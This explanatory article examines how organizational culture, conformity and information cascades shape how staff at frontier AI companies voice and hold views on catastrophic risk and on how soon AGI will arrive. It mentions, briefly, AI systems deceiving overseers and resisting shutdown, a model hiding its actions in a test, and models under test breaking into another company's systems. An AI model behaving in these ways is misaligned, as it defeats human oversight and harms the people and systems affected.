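# Organizational culture, conformity and groupthink in how frontier AI companies discuss risk

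## What a company's culture can change: what staff say and what they believe

Organizational culture is the set of assumptions and habits that people in a workplace share, including their sense of which opinions they can voice freely and which will hurt them. In the companies that build the most capable AI systems, these include opinions on whether the systems could kill a great many people, which staff disagree about. Some have argued their views publicly in resignation posts and open letters, and outsiders have wondered how much of what they read is conviction and how much is company habit. Social psychologists have studied how a group changes what its members say and think since at least the 1950s, and the distinctions they draw are useful for answering that question.

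*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) uses the term "frontier AI company" only for xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also calls them "frontier labs" because their staff often do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, all five have published safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence beyond that.

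Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that it causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several routes that people worry about: someone uses AI to design a biological weapon, a system deceives its overseers and resists attempts to shut it down, or AI improves AI faster than humans can follow. Insiders express the overall risk as one number, "p(doom)", which is a best guess at the probability of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and people often estimate the odds of different outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put human extinction within the next decade at over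 10%. Because these outcomes differ, two people who agree completely could give those two figures. Axios added that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Work inside the companies divides roughly in two. Capabilities teams make models more able or turn them into products. Safety teams look for the harm models could do, measure it and try to reduce it. A large part of safety work is alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. But a person's job title isn't a reliable guide to their opinions. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew over 110 million views on X, had spent three years doing capabilities work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data.

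### Voiced views and held views

An employee's public estimate of AI risk may be higher or lower than the one she privately believes. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced posts in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear. By his account, their public view is milder than their private one. When Hubinger backed Coxon, some observers suspected calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, which would mean the public view was more alarming than the private one. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, replied that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival and that he and his colleagues were simply scared.

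A sincere post and a strategic one can use the same words, so reading the posts more closely won't show whether their writers believe them. Indirect signs of belief include whether people answer differently when they are anonymous and whether they give up money or a job for a conviction. Silence is even harder to interpret, because an employee who raises no concern may have none or may have decided to withhold it.

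An anonymous poll can reveal what staff privately think if a company's culture has changed only what they say, but it can't reveal that the culture has changed what they believe, because staff will sincerely report the new belief. A chief executive who hears no objections can't tell from the silence whether staff are withholding their doubts, whether the culture has changed their beliefs, or whether they have looked at the evidence and found nothing to object to.

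### Four causes of agreement

When most of a team gives similar estimates, social pressure is one possible reason. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard complained that their colleagues used "group influence" to mean several different things, and they distinguished two. Under normative influence, people conform to what others expect of them, to gain acceptance or avoid a penalty, and can say things they don't believe. Under informational influence, they accept what others say "as evidence about reality", which normally leads to what the textbook *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* calls private acceptance, a real change of opinion.

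Deutsch and Gerard's experiment shows how one might separate the two. They asked 101 New York University students to pick which of three lines matched another, an easy task, after learning three other participants' answers. The experimenters supplied those answers, which were unanimous and plainly wrong on 12 of every 18 rounds. Over two sets of 18 rounds, students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons instead of speaking made 5.92. People who judged the lines alone, in Solomon Asch's earlier version of the experiment, averaged well under one. Most of the conformity therefore remained behind the partitions, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that students were also treating the others' answers as information. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because some students didn't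 realize they were anonymous.

Another set of students also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters promised Broadway tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, these students copied wrong answers twice as often, and their errors rose to an average of 12.47. Seven of the fifteen mentioned unprompted that they had felt an obligation to the others. Colleagues who hold stock in the same company have a larger shared interest than these students did.

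Anyone can see the right answer when comparing lines, but not when estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe. That probably makes influence stronger, since students erred more when they judged the lines from memory. But Deutsch and Gerard also reasoned that people give their neighbors' opinions less weight when they know the neighbors are just as unsure. They had no data on this point, which is the most relevant one for AI lab staff guessing at p(doom).

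Colleagues can also agree without having influenced each other. They may have seen the same evidence, such as internal test results, and separately drawn the same conclusion. Selection can also produce agreement without changing anyone's mind, if the company hires people who already agree and those who disagree leave.

All four causes appear in the interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, seven of whom worked at frontier companies and four of whom had left one. Lab staff took the prospect of AI that improves itself more seriously than academics did. One said that leaders raise the subject themselves and encourage staff to think about it, which could influence staff by setting a norm or by giving them information. Another said he or she had seen first-hand how fast systems improved, while earlier objections "just turned out to be false." Lab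 researchers also described "deep believers" leaving academia to join the companies. More skeptical interviewees noted that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

The academics also faced cultural pressure. One professor described skepticism as cultural, saying that people who don't criticize seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that raising such scenarios risked getting a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Differences between lab and university opinion therefore reflect both cultures, as well as any difference in the evidence each group has.

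### A recruit who moves from 5% to 15%

A hypothetical researcher joins a frontier AI company and, on her first day, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5%. A year later, she says 15%. Her first estimate matches the median answer AI researchers gave to that question in a 2023 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave much higher numbers.

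Perhaps she still believes the risk is 5%, but her team treats low numbers as a sign that someone hasn't thought hard, so she gives a higher one at lunch. This is normative influence, and it makes what she says differ from what she believes. She would answer 5% in an anonymous poll and might say 5% to an old friend, and her stated figure should drop soon after she changes jobs. On a team that considers worry melodramatic, she might say 2%.

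Informational influence would change what she believes. If her colleagues average 25% and she gives their judgment the same weight as her own, she moves from 5% to 15%. She then gives the same answer anonymously as in public, and she keeps that estimate when she changes employers. When asked for reasons, she cites people she respects more than results she has seen. If she learns that her colleagues took their 25% from one another, she should become less confident, because twenty opinions copied from one source are about as much evidence as the original opinion.

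If evidence raised her estimate from 5% to 15%, Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much she needed. The rule multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence. Her odds rose from 1:19 to 3:17, so she must have seen results about 3.4 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A test in which a model hid its actions from its overseers might be part of that evidence, while a smooth product launch would slightly lower her estimate. Her estimate should jump when results arrive, whoever she has been talking to, and an outsider who saw the same results should move too. Comparing her with an outsider is hard, because companies keep many of those results confidential.

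Selection can make a workplace look responsible for a change of mind that was coming anyway. An employee whose risk estimate has risen to 15% may have taken the job because her worry was already growing. If so, someone on the same path who turned down the offer would also be at 15% by now. The effect is easier to see in a team's average. Suppose nine people on a team of ten put the risk at 3% and one puts it at 23%, for a mean of 5%. Over a year, five of the people at 3% leave and five newcomers at 23% replace them. The mean is now 15%, though nobody has changed their estimate. Only records that follow each person would show that the rise came from turnover.

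A real recruit would experience a mix of these, because even the evidence she sees depends on which results her colleagues forward to her. Deutsch and Gerard thought the two kinds of social influence usually occur together. A company could get a baseline by asking recruits for a signed estimate on their first day, but this might also make them harder to sway. When Deutsch and Gerard had students write down and sign their own answers before learning the group's, errors in the face-to-face setting fell from 7.08 to 2.52. Among students separated by partitions, even writing answers on an erasable pad that nobody else would see reduced errors from 5.92 to 3.90.

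### Where the evidence comes from

Public evidence about the labs rarely follows one person through time. Much of it consists of first-person accounts by insiders, who know a great deal about their employer but have a stake in how it sounds. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move from a grant-making foundation to the AI company. He told readers that he had shown the essay to both organizations' communications staff before publishing, and that he spoke only for himself. Hindsight can also distort memoirs, because an author who has since quit or grown rich may remember her early doubts differently.

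Resignation statements come from people with less reason to please the company. Coxon could also compare two employers. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". The comparison is valuable, but it is one man's view, based on the teams he knew. People who resign and publish their reasons aren't typical, because staff who think their company behaves well don't resign in protest, and many who leave for other reasons post nothing. Staying doesn't imply contentment either. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic and stayed there, called the view that Coxon expressed "a common sentiment amongst my peers", though her peers may not be typical of staff, since people partly choose their peers.

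Reporters who grant anonymity can reach staff who would never speak under their own names, but they tend to hear from people who are worried or have a case to make. An anonymous source's interests can still be clear. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an account of researchers' power inside the labs, a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, while a White House official praised the company as a partner. Readers can't tell how many other people the reporter asked, or what they said.

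Open letters show how many people signed, but the signatories are self-selected. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signatory list for one July 2026 letter, saved on the day the letter was released. The list has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. It can't show how many of their colleagues read the letter and declined to sign, or why.

Surveys come closest to counting everyone, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded. Before the discussion began at a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave an average estimate of 50.5% on nearly the same question that had drawn a median of 5% from researchers in 2023. The most obvious explanation is that worried people go to talks about AI risk, although the surveys also differed in format and were more than two years apart. Wording can matter just as much. Responsible AI UK's *Are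 AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that extinction did not dominate the answers when a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worries them most about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) described another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The same person could give all these answers without contradiction. AI researchers in general are also a different group from lab staff. Field and colleagues did reach lab staff, but only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk.

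### The main events, 2020 to 2026

In December 2020 Google and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru parted ways in a dispute over a paper, and in 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause. That May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk was published, and in November the OpenAI board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team during a dispute over its exit agreements, and in June current and former lab staff published a letter on the right to warn. Companies bid fiercely for researchers in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into another company's systems. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was published a week later and soon had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan,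 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Coxon resigned in September. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Amodei called for the industry to slow down that month and that Altman agreed. On October 1 OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

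## The shared belief that human-level AI is close

Staff at frontier AI companies disagree about how dangerous AGI would be, but many of them expect it within years. People can reach the same forecast separately, but it becomes a norm when colleagues expect it of one another, approving of agreement and penalizing doubt. Reporters have described the belief in most detail at OpenAI, where it appears in the founding documents and the pay scale and at office parties.

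### The charter, the vote and the pay scale

OpenAI's founders planned for dangerous technology before they had built any. Before the public launch in December 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk, in an email OpenAI has since published, that the board would have to consent before the lab released anything that might compromise "the safety of humanity". The plan was to mention this rule in researchers' employment contracts, so recruits would have learned when they signed that their employer thought it might create something that dangerous. By early 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars of computing power to build AGI.

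In its 2018 charter, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also writes that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain", so employees can accept the charter without believing in any particular date. The charter is harder to accept for someone who thinks that AGI will never come, or that nobody should build it, because all of OpenAI's plans there end with AGI. OpenAI promises to try to build AGI itself and will also count its mission as fulfilled if it helps others to do so. If a careful rival gets close first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping, and suggests as a trigger a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years.

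The journalist Karen Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, written for MIT Technology Review, that OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Half of them bet that it was likely within 15 years, or by 2035. Their estimates differed widely and most people treated the vote as fun, so an employee could apparently name a late date without much trouble, but the vote still assumed that AGI would arrive.

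Hao also found that commitment to the charter affected pay. OpenAI assigned its technical staff to levels, and the criteria for each level covered engineering skill, research direction and how far a person should have absorbed the mission. Junior staff had to understand and internalize the charter, more senior staff had to make sure that their team's projects fitted it, and those higher still had to hold colleagues accountable for upholding it. That last requirement probably matters most for conformity, because it makes watching other people's commitment part of a senior employee's job. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) repeated the detail that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, recited the charter "like scripture".

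The ladder rewarded loyalty to a mission and didn't require a forecast of when AGI would arrive. An engineer who expected AGI in 2070 could have met every requirement, but one who thought AGI was a fantasy would have struggled with having to internalize a plan for managing it. A spreadsheet can't show how strictly managers applied the column.

### Chants, an effigy and a bunker

By 2022 the belief had a slogan at OpenAI, "feel the AGI". In "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" (The Atlantic, November 2023), Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, constantly urged colleagues to "feel the AGI" and led employees in chanting the phrase at the 2022 holiday party. Staff also made a "Feel the AGI" emoji for the company's Slack. Hao and Warzel drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. They also reported that Sutskever commissioned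 a wooden figure to represent an unaligned AI and set fire to it at a retreat for the company's leaders, a story also told in Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy to show his commitment* (2023).

In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao writes that the effigy stood for an AGI that had seemed aligned but turned out to be deceiving its makers, and that Sutskever told the others OpenAI's duty was to destroy it. She also reports that he told a group of new researchers in 2023 that the company would build a bunker before it released AGI, and that entering it would be optional. Fortune (2025) retold the episode and described him as planning for the day his team reached AGI first.

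A doubter can dispute a forecast with data, but when her colleagues' slogan is "feel the AGI", she can only say that she doesn't feel it. A new researcher who hears the chief scientist mention the bunker in passing also learns what senior people assume. But a chant at a party is weak evidence of what anyone believes, since people join in because it's funny or because everyone else has. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, when no prize was at stake, students conformed more face to face than behind partitions.

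Through the effigy and the bunker, Sutskever showed colleagues both that he expected AGI soon and that it frightened him. This doesn't fit the idea that the norm is plain optimism.

Hao has described this in religious terms. She told TechCrunch that some interviewees' voices "were shaking from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI", and in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* she spoke of "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley. She interviewed many insiders, and her descriptions of what they did are valuable. But "quasi-religious" implies that people believe without good evidence, and insiders and their critics disagree about whether they had good evidence.

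### Long hours, equity and other companies

Calvin French-Owen's memoir, "Reflections on OpenAI" (July 2025), is a calmer account by someone with no obvious grievance. He had co-founded a successful data company before he joined OpenAI as an engineer in May 2024, and he left after about a year. According to Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, he said there was no drama behind his decision and he wanted a new beginning. He had helped build Codex, an AI agent that writes software, in a seven-week sprint. Gizmodo quoted him calling the sprint a highlight of his career and the "hardest I've worked in nearly a decade". He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, got up with a newborn at 5:30 and was back in the office at seven.

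French-Owen found OpenAI a more serious place than outsiders might expect, partly because staff felt that a lot depended on getting AGI right. He also described the path to AGI as a three-horse race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He assumed that AGI can be reached, a point people inside these companies rarely need to argue.

Hard work can strengthen a belief. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women read embarrassing material aloud before they could join a discussion group, which turned out to be dull. These women rated the group more highly than women who had got in easily. An engineer who has given up her evenings for AGI has a similar motive to think it's close and that it matters. She also has less time to see friends who would tell her otherwise. Employees can have a financial motive too. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's stock-based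 pay averaged about $1.5 million per worker across a staff of roughly 4,000, and the value of that stock depends on what investors expect AI to become.

There is less public material on daily life at the other companies. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who visited Anthropic in 2023, met employees who worried constantly about what they were building. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told him that some of them thought systems as capable as a college-educated person were perhaps five to ten years away. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in a memo to staff working on the company's Gemini models that the "final race" to AGI was under way, and he recommended a 60-hour week. The memo links long hours to the forecast more explicitly than anything French-Owen described, but it doesn't show how staff reacted.

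A frontier company can employ a prominent doubter, as Meta did with Yann LeCun, for years its best-known AI scientist. LeCun maintained that AGI was "not around the corner", according to Forward Future, which compared his view with the shorter forecasts of Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He was senior and famous enough to say so safely, so his case doesn't show what a junior colleague could say. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". By the end of the year LeCun had announced he was leaving to pursue a different technical approach at his own company.

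His departure looks like selection, and so does much of the recruitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are "very optimistic about how powerful the present techniques are" are more likely to join the companies. If he is right, the slogans and the pay scale may matter mostly because they attract believers and make doubters feel they would be happier elsewhere.

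### What the belief does to an estimate of risk

Expecting AGI soon raises a person's estimate of catastrophic risk even if she thinks AGI is no more dangerous than anyone else does. If only AGI could cause a catastrophe, the chance of one by 2035 is the product of two factors:

P(catastrophe by 2035) = P(AGI by 2035) × P(catastrophe by 2035, given AGI by 2035)

Two engineers might both put the second factor, the risk if AGI is built, at 10%. One works at a frontier lab and gives AGI by 2035 a 90% chance, so her estimate of the overall risk is 9%. The other works at a university and gives it a 9% chance, so hers is 0.9%. Their estimates differ tenfold because they disagree about when AGI will arrive, even though they agree about how dangerous it would be. A debate about alignment might not reveal the source of their disagreement.

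Outsiders' actual forecasts have differed by that much. In late 2025, according to The Information, traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2036. With a second factor of 10%, that makes the risk about 5%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events, gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050. Linear interpolation gives a chance of about 6% by 2035, which makes the risk 0.6%.

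The product leaves out catastrophes that weaker AI could cause, such as an epidemic engineered with a system well short of AGI. Suppose both engineers think there is a 1% chance of such a catastrophe if AGI doesn't arrive by 2035. The lab engineer's total becomes 9.1% and the academic's becomes 1.8%, so the gap shrinks from tenfold to about fivefold. The two factors also affect each other. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might think a world that got it in 2031 would be badly unprepared, and so put the second factor well above 10%.

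On a team that treats AGI's arrival as settled, people's p(doom) estimates mostly reflect how hard they think alignment is. Colleagues may disagree loudly about this and feel that the team is very open, but someone who doubts that AGI is coming has no obvious way to join the discussion.

Employees can also overlook the decision whether to build AGI at all. Unlike the chance of an earthquake, the chance of AGI by 2035 depends partly on what the companies do. An employee who puts it at 90% is assuming, among other things, that she and her colleagues will keep working. If she treats the 90% as a fact that doesn't depend on them, she is left to decide only how to build AGI. Many staff do have an answer to whether they should build it, which is that a rival would do so anyway.

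By autumn 2026, AI company leaders were openly debating how fast to go. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubted that any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that Altman and Brockman wanted the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. The belief that AGI is imminent hasn't stopped leaders from discussing restraint, and it may be why they started. Both positions still concern how fast AI should advance and how intelligent it should become, and they offer little support for the view that the companies shouldn't build superintelligence at all.

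### How many of the staff share it

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that only a minority of employees would name reducing existential risk from AI (the danger of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) as their top reason for joining. A much larger number would name reducing risk of some kind, or the charter's other principles. He warned that he was relying on strong impressions, without survey data. Readers might also be suspicious because Altman and another executive reviewed his draft, but Hilton stood by his description of the staff when he revisited the post in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. He had become less sure of what the leaders had believed.

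His account is about motives, and people can expect AGI soon without worrying about extinction. An engineer might join because she thinks AGI is three years away and wants to be there when it is built. He gives better evidence that not everyone shared the belief when he says that some capabilities researchers expected AGI to take a long time and were skeptical of trying to reduce its risks so early. By his rough count, 100 of the company's researchers worked on capabilities at the time, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy.

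OpenAI then grew from about 1,000 employees when French-Owen arrived in May 2024 to 3,000 a year later. By then he was in the top 30% by tenure, so roughly 70% of the staff had joined after him and had missed the chant at the holiday party. Fortune's *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024) contrasted the early employees, who had come to work on AGI, with those hired after ChatGPT from product, sales and marketing jobs. A salesperson can do her job well without any view on AGI. French-Owen saw more safety work on practical harms, such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, than on AI that seeks power or rapidly improves itself. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao has remarked on how little thought many staff give to such questions.

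The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Is OpenAI OK?* (2024) that most of the people behind OpenAI's early bet on larger models had left and that careerists were replacing them. He expected the company to lose its creativity and become "just another place to work". Gwern was judging from outside, and OpenAI was still releasing some of the world's strongest models two years later, so if it lost something when the early believers left, it could manage without it. Newcomers may also have picked up the belief from those who stayed. Repeating the vote that Hao described and separating the answers by year of joining would be an easy way to find out whether newcomers share the belief.

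### The record of progress

Insiders saw the results before the public did, which gave them a reason to expect AGI that didn't depend on slogans. Gwern dates the end of GPT-4's training to about August 2022. OpenAI already had the model when Sutskever led the chant that December, and released it in March 2023. Some of the people chanting had probably used GPT-4, though from outside the chant looks like an act of faith.

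Insiders have also made forecasts specific enough to check. In August 2023, Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview that within two or three years, a person who talked to a model for an hour might find it much like a generally well-educated human. Models reached that point on schedule. OpenAI set a goal of having an "intern-level" AI research tool by September 2026, which Octagon AI recorded beforehand. That month OpenAI announced that, by its own assessment, it had one. Its leaders also spoke that week of AGI having arrived, but this is weak evidence that human-level AI is close, because people who already believe it is close are the most likely to say so.

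Measurements by outsiders are more useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, nearly five doublings in twenty months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so they cover only part of what people mean by AGI. Mathematics is a different kind of test, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on what anyone at the company believes. Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. Two months later, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis,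 as Understanding AI recounted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Many outsiders expected much slower progress. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python programs until about 2025, though it probably already could. The superforecasters' 1% chance of AGI by 2030 can't be scored yet, but it looks far too low. The employees who sounded like zealots in 2020 were more accurate about the speed of progress than most of the people who found them strange.

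Some employees have also kept the belief after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and criticized it publicly, thought the company was "fairly close" to AGI and unprepared for it, according to The Decoder. He no longer had colleagues there to please, so he probably meant it, although he could have formed a sincere belief from their opinions as easily as from test results. He has since pushed back some of his forecasts, and now expects AI that can program autonomously in the early 2030s. Sutskever also left in 2024, and by late 2025 he expected AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Neither man seems to be repeating a slogan, and the upper end of Sutskever's range is much later than the mood at the holiday party suggested.

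Hao reported in 2020 that OpenAI stood out for its confidence that existing techniques would lead to AGI if researchers scaled them up and combined them well. Some of the insiders' accuracy is luck that looks like foresight in hindsight. We know about them only because their approach worked, and groups that were just as sure of some other route, and wrong, didn't become frontier companies.

A team can also pressure people into a belief that happens to be true, so being right doesn't show that nobody enforced the norm. If doubters have learned to keep quiet, leaders lose a warning signal, because employees will sound equally confident whether progress is speeding up or stalling. Outside measurements such as METR's can partly replace that signal for the first factor, but they do much less for the second. An employee has good reason to trust her colleagues about how capable the next model will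 be, since they have been right before. Their 10% estimate for catastrophe given AGI has no such record behind it, because a colleague who says 1% and one who says 50% would both have expected to be alive in December 2026.

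## How colleagues' opinions shift one another

An employee who wants to know how dangerous AGI would be has to rely on arguments, some test results and the opinions of her colleagues. Those opinions can mislead her. She can go along with a majority that she privately doubts, or copy colleagues who were themselves copying. She and people who already agree with her can also talk one another into a more extreme view. Researchers have tested these effects, mostly on students, but nobody appears to have published measurements of them inside a frontier AI company. Any conclusion about the labs is therefore an inference from those experiments.

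### Going along with a majority

Deutsch and Gerard adapted their line-judging task from Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports on 123 college students who each answered aloud in a group where everyone else was working for Asch. Although the wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never gave in, and a few gave in on nearly every round.

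Asch interviewed the students afterwards, and their reasons covered both kinds of social influence. Some had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right." Some went along so as not to spoil his results. Many suspected that the others were following the first person to answer, or had fallen for an optical illusion, but gave the majority's answer anyway. Other students came to believe that the majority was right but kept reporting what they saw because they felt obliged to. A lab employee like them would say 5% in a meeting while thinking that her colleagues' 25% was probably the better estimate. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done it, which is a reason to be careful with claims in memoirs that colleagues didn't sway the writer.

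Conformity rose little once the majority reached three. Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. With more opponents the rate stayed between 31% and 37%, even with 15. If this carries over to a company, a chat channel with hundreds of members may put little more pressure on a doubter than three colleagues at lunch. The pressure might even be lower in the channel, because people there don't speak face to face, and separating students with partitions reduced conformity somewhat in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. But those students were also anonymous, while an employee's name appears next to everything she posts.

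In Asch's experiments, students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave correct answers. They felt warmly towards this partner but denied that he was the reason for their independence. Asch then tried allies who disagreed with the majority but were also wrong. A dissenter whose answer lay between the majority's and the truth reduced errors by about a third. When the dissenter's answer was even further from the truth than the majority's, errors fell more, to 9%. By analogy, if a team puts a risk at 25%, an employee who privately puts it at 5% might speak more freely after a colleague says 60%, even though the colleague's estimate is further from her own.

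Asch also tested what happened when students lost their ally partway through the experiment. When the ally joined the majority after six rounds, students began to conform about as often as if they had never had one. When he left the room instead, their errors rose less. A skeptic who resigns from a lab may therefore leave her colleagues more willing to disagree than one who stays and adopts the majority view. However, Asch observed the students for only a few more rounds, a much shorter period than the absence that follows a resignation.

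Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, reviewed 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task. They found that conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s, and that it tended to be higher in countries that value the group over the individual. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern, each sitting with five confederates, and still found an error rate of 33%, compared with Asch's 36.8%. Neither scores on a short intelligence test nor self-esteem predicted who conformed in the sample as a whole, so there is little reason to think that clever and confident researchers are immune.

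Franzen and Mader offered about half of the students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and those students' error rate fell to 25%. Deutsch and Gerard's Broadway tickets had the opposite effect, but the tickets rewarded whole groups, while the francs rewarded individuals for their own answers. Stock in an AI company is more like the tickets, because an engineer earns nothing extra if her own estimate of the risk turns out to be right. A franc is also very little money, so the Bern result doesn't show how people behave when a fortune is at stake.

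The second part of the Bern experiment is closer to life in an AI lab because it dealt with opinions. Franzen and Mader asked the same students five political questions after the confederates had all given the same answer. When the group said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they shouldn't. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The students answered in front of the group, so the gap may reflect only what they were willing to say. Franzen and Mader also pointed out that many of the students may have rarely thought about these questions. Someone who has worked on alignment for five years has thought a great deal about p(doom), and is probably harder to sway than a student who has rarely thought about trade unions.

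In both the Asch and Bern experiments, the majority gave no reasons. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes an early study of attitudes to divorce in which the confederates gave reasons for their opinions. That is closer to what colleagues do, but it makes social pressure harder to distinguish from persuasion.

The Bern students were also strangers to the confederates, whereas colleagues at a lab may have known each other for years. The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. Bond and Smith cite a Japanese study that found much more conformity among friends than among strangers, and another that compared three kinds of relationship and didn't find the expected differences. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who conformed more when the majority belonged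 to their own group. The effect could therefore be stronger at a lab than in Bern, though Franzen and Mader suggested that friends may find it easier to disagree.

### Copying earlier choices

People can also end up with the wrong shared view when nobody feels any pressure and everyone wants only to be right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen through an information cascade. A cascade begins when it makes sense for a person to follow earlier choices whatever her own information suggests.

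Suppose a lab's staff post one after another in a chat thread, each saying whether they think a new model is safe to release. Before any testing, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each person has run her own tests, which point to the right answer 70% of the time. She can see the earlier posts but not the test results behind them.

The first person posts whatever her tests suggest. If the second person's tests agree with her post, he posts the same. If they disagree, he has one result on each side, and we assume he follows his own. Either way, his post reveals his result. If the first two posts match, the third person can infer that two results favor that answer, so she copies it even if her own tests favor the other one. Her post therefore reveals nothing about her tests, which leaves the fourth person in the same position, so he copies too, as does everyone after him. If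 the first two posts differ, they cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they differ, and the next pair begins again with the same odds. So the probability that the cascade, when it comes, is wrong is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

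That figure is the same whether ten people post or ten thousand. A cascade also usually starts early, with only about a 1% chance that none has begun after ten posts. Nine people who instead shared their test results and went with the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time, and 25 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

| How the group decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
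| One person decides alone | 30% |
| A colleague who is right 71% of the time posts first | 29% |
| Cascade in which undecided people toss a coin | 25% |
| Cascade in which undecided people follow their own tests | 16% |
| Five people share their results and take a majority | 16% |
| Nine people do the same | 10% |
| Twenty-five people do the same | 2% |

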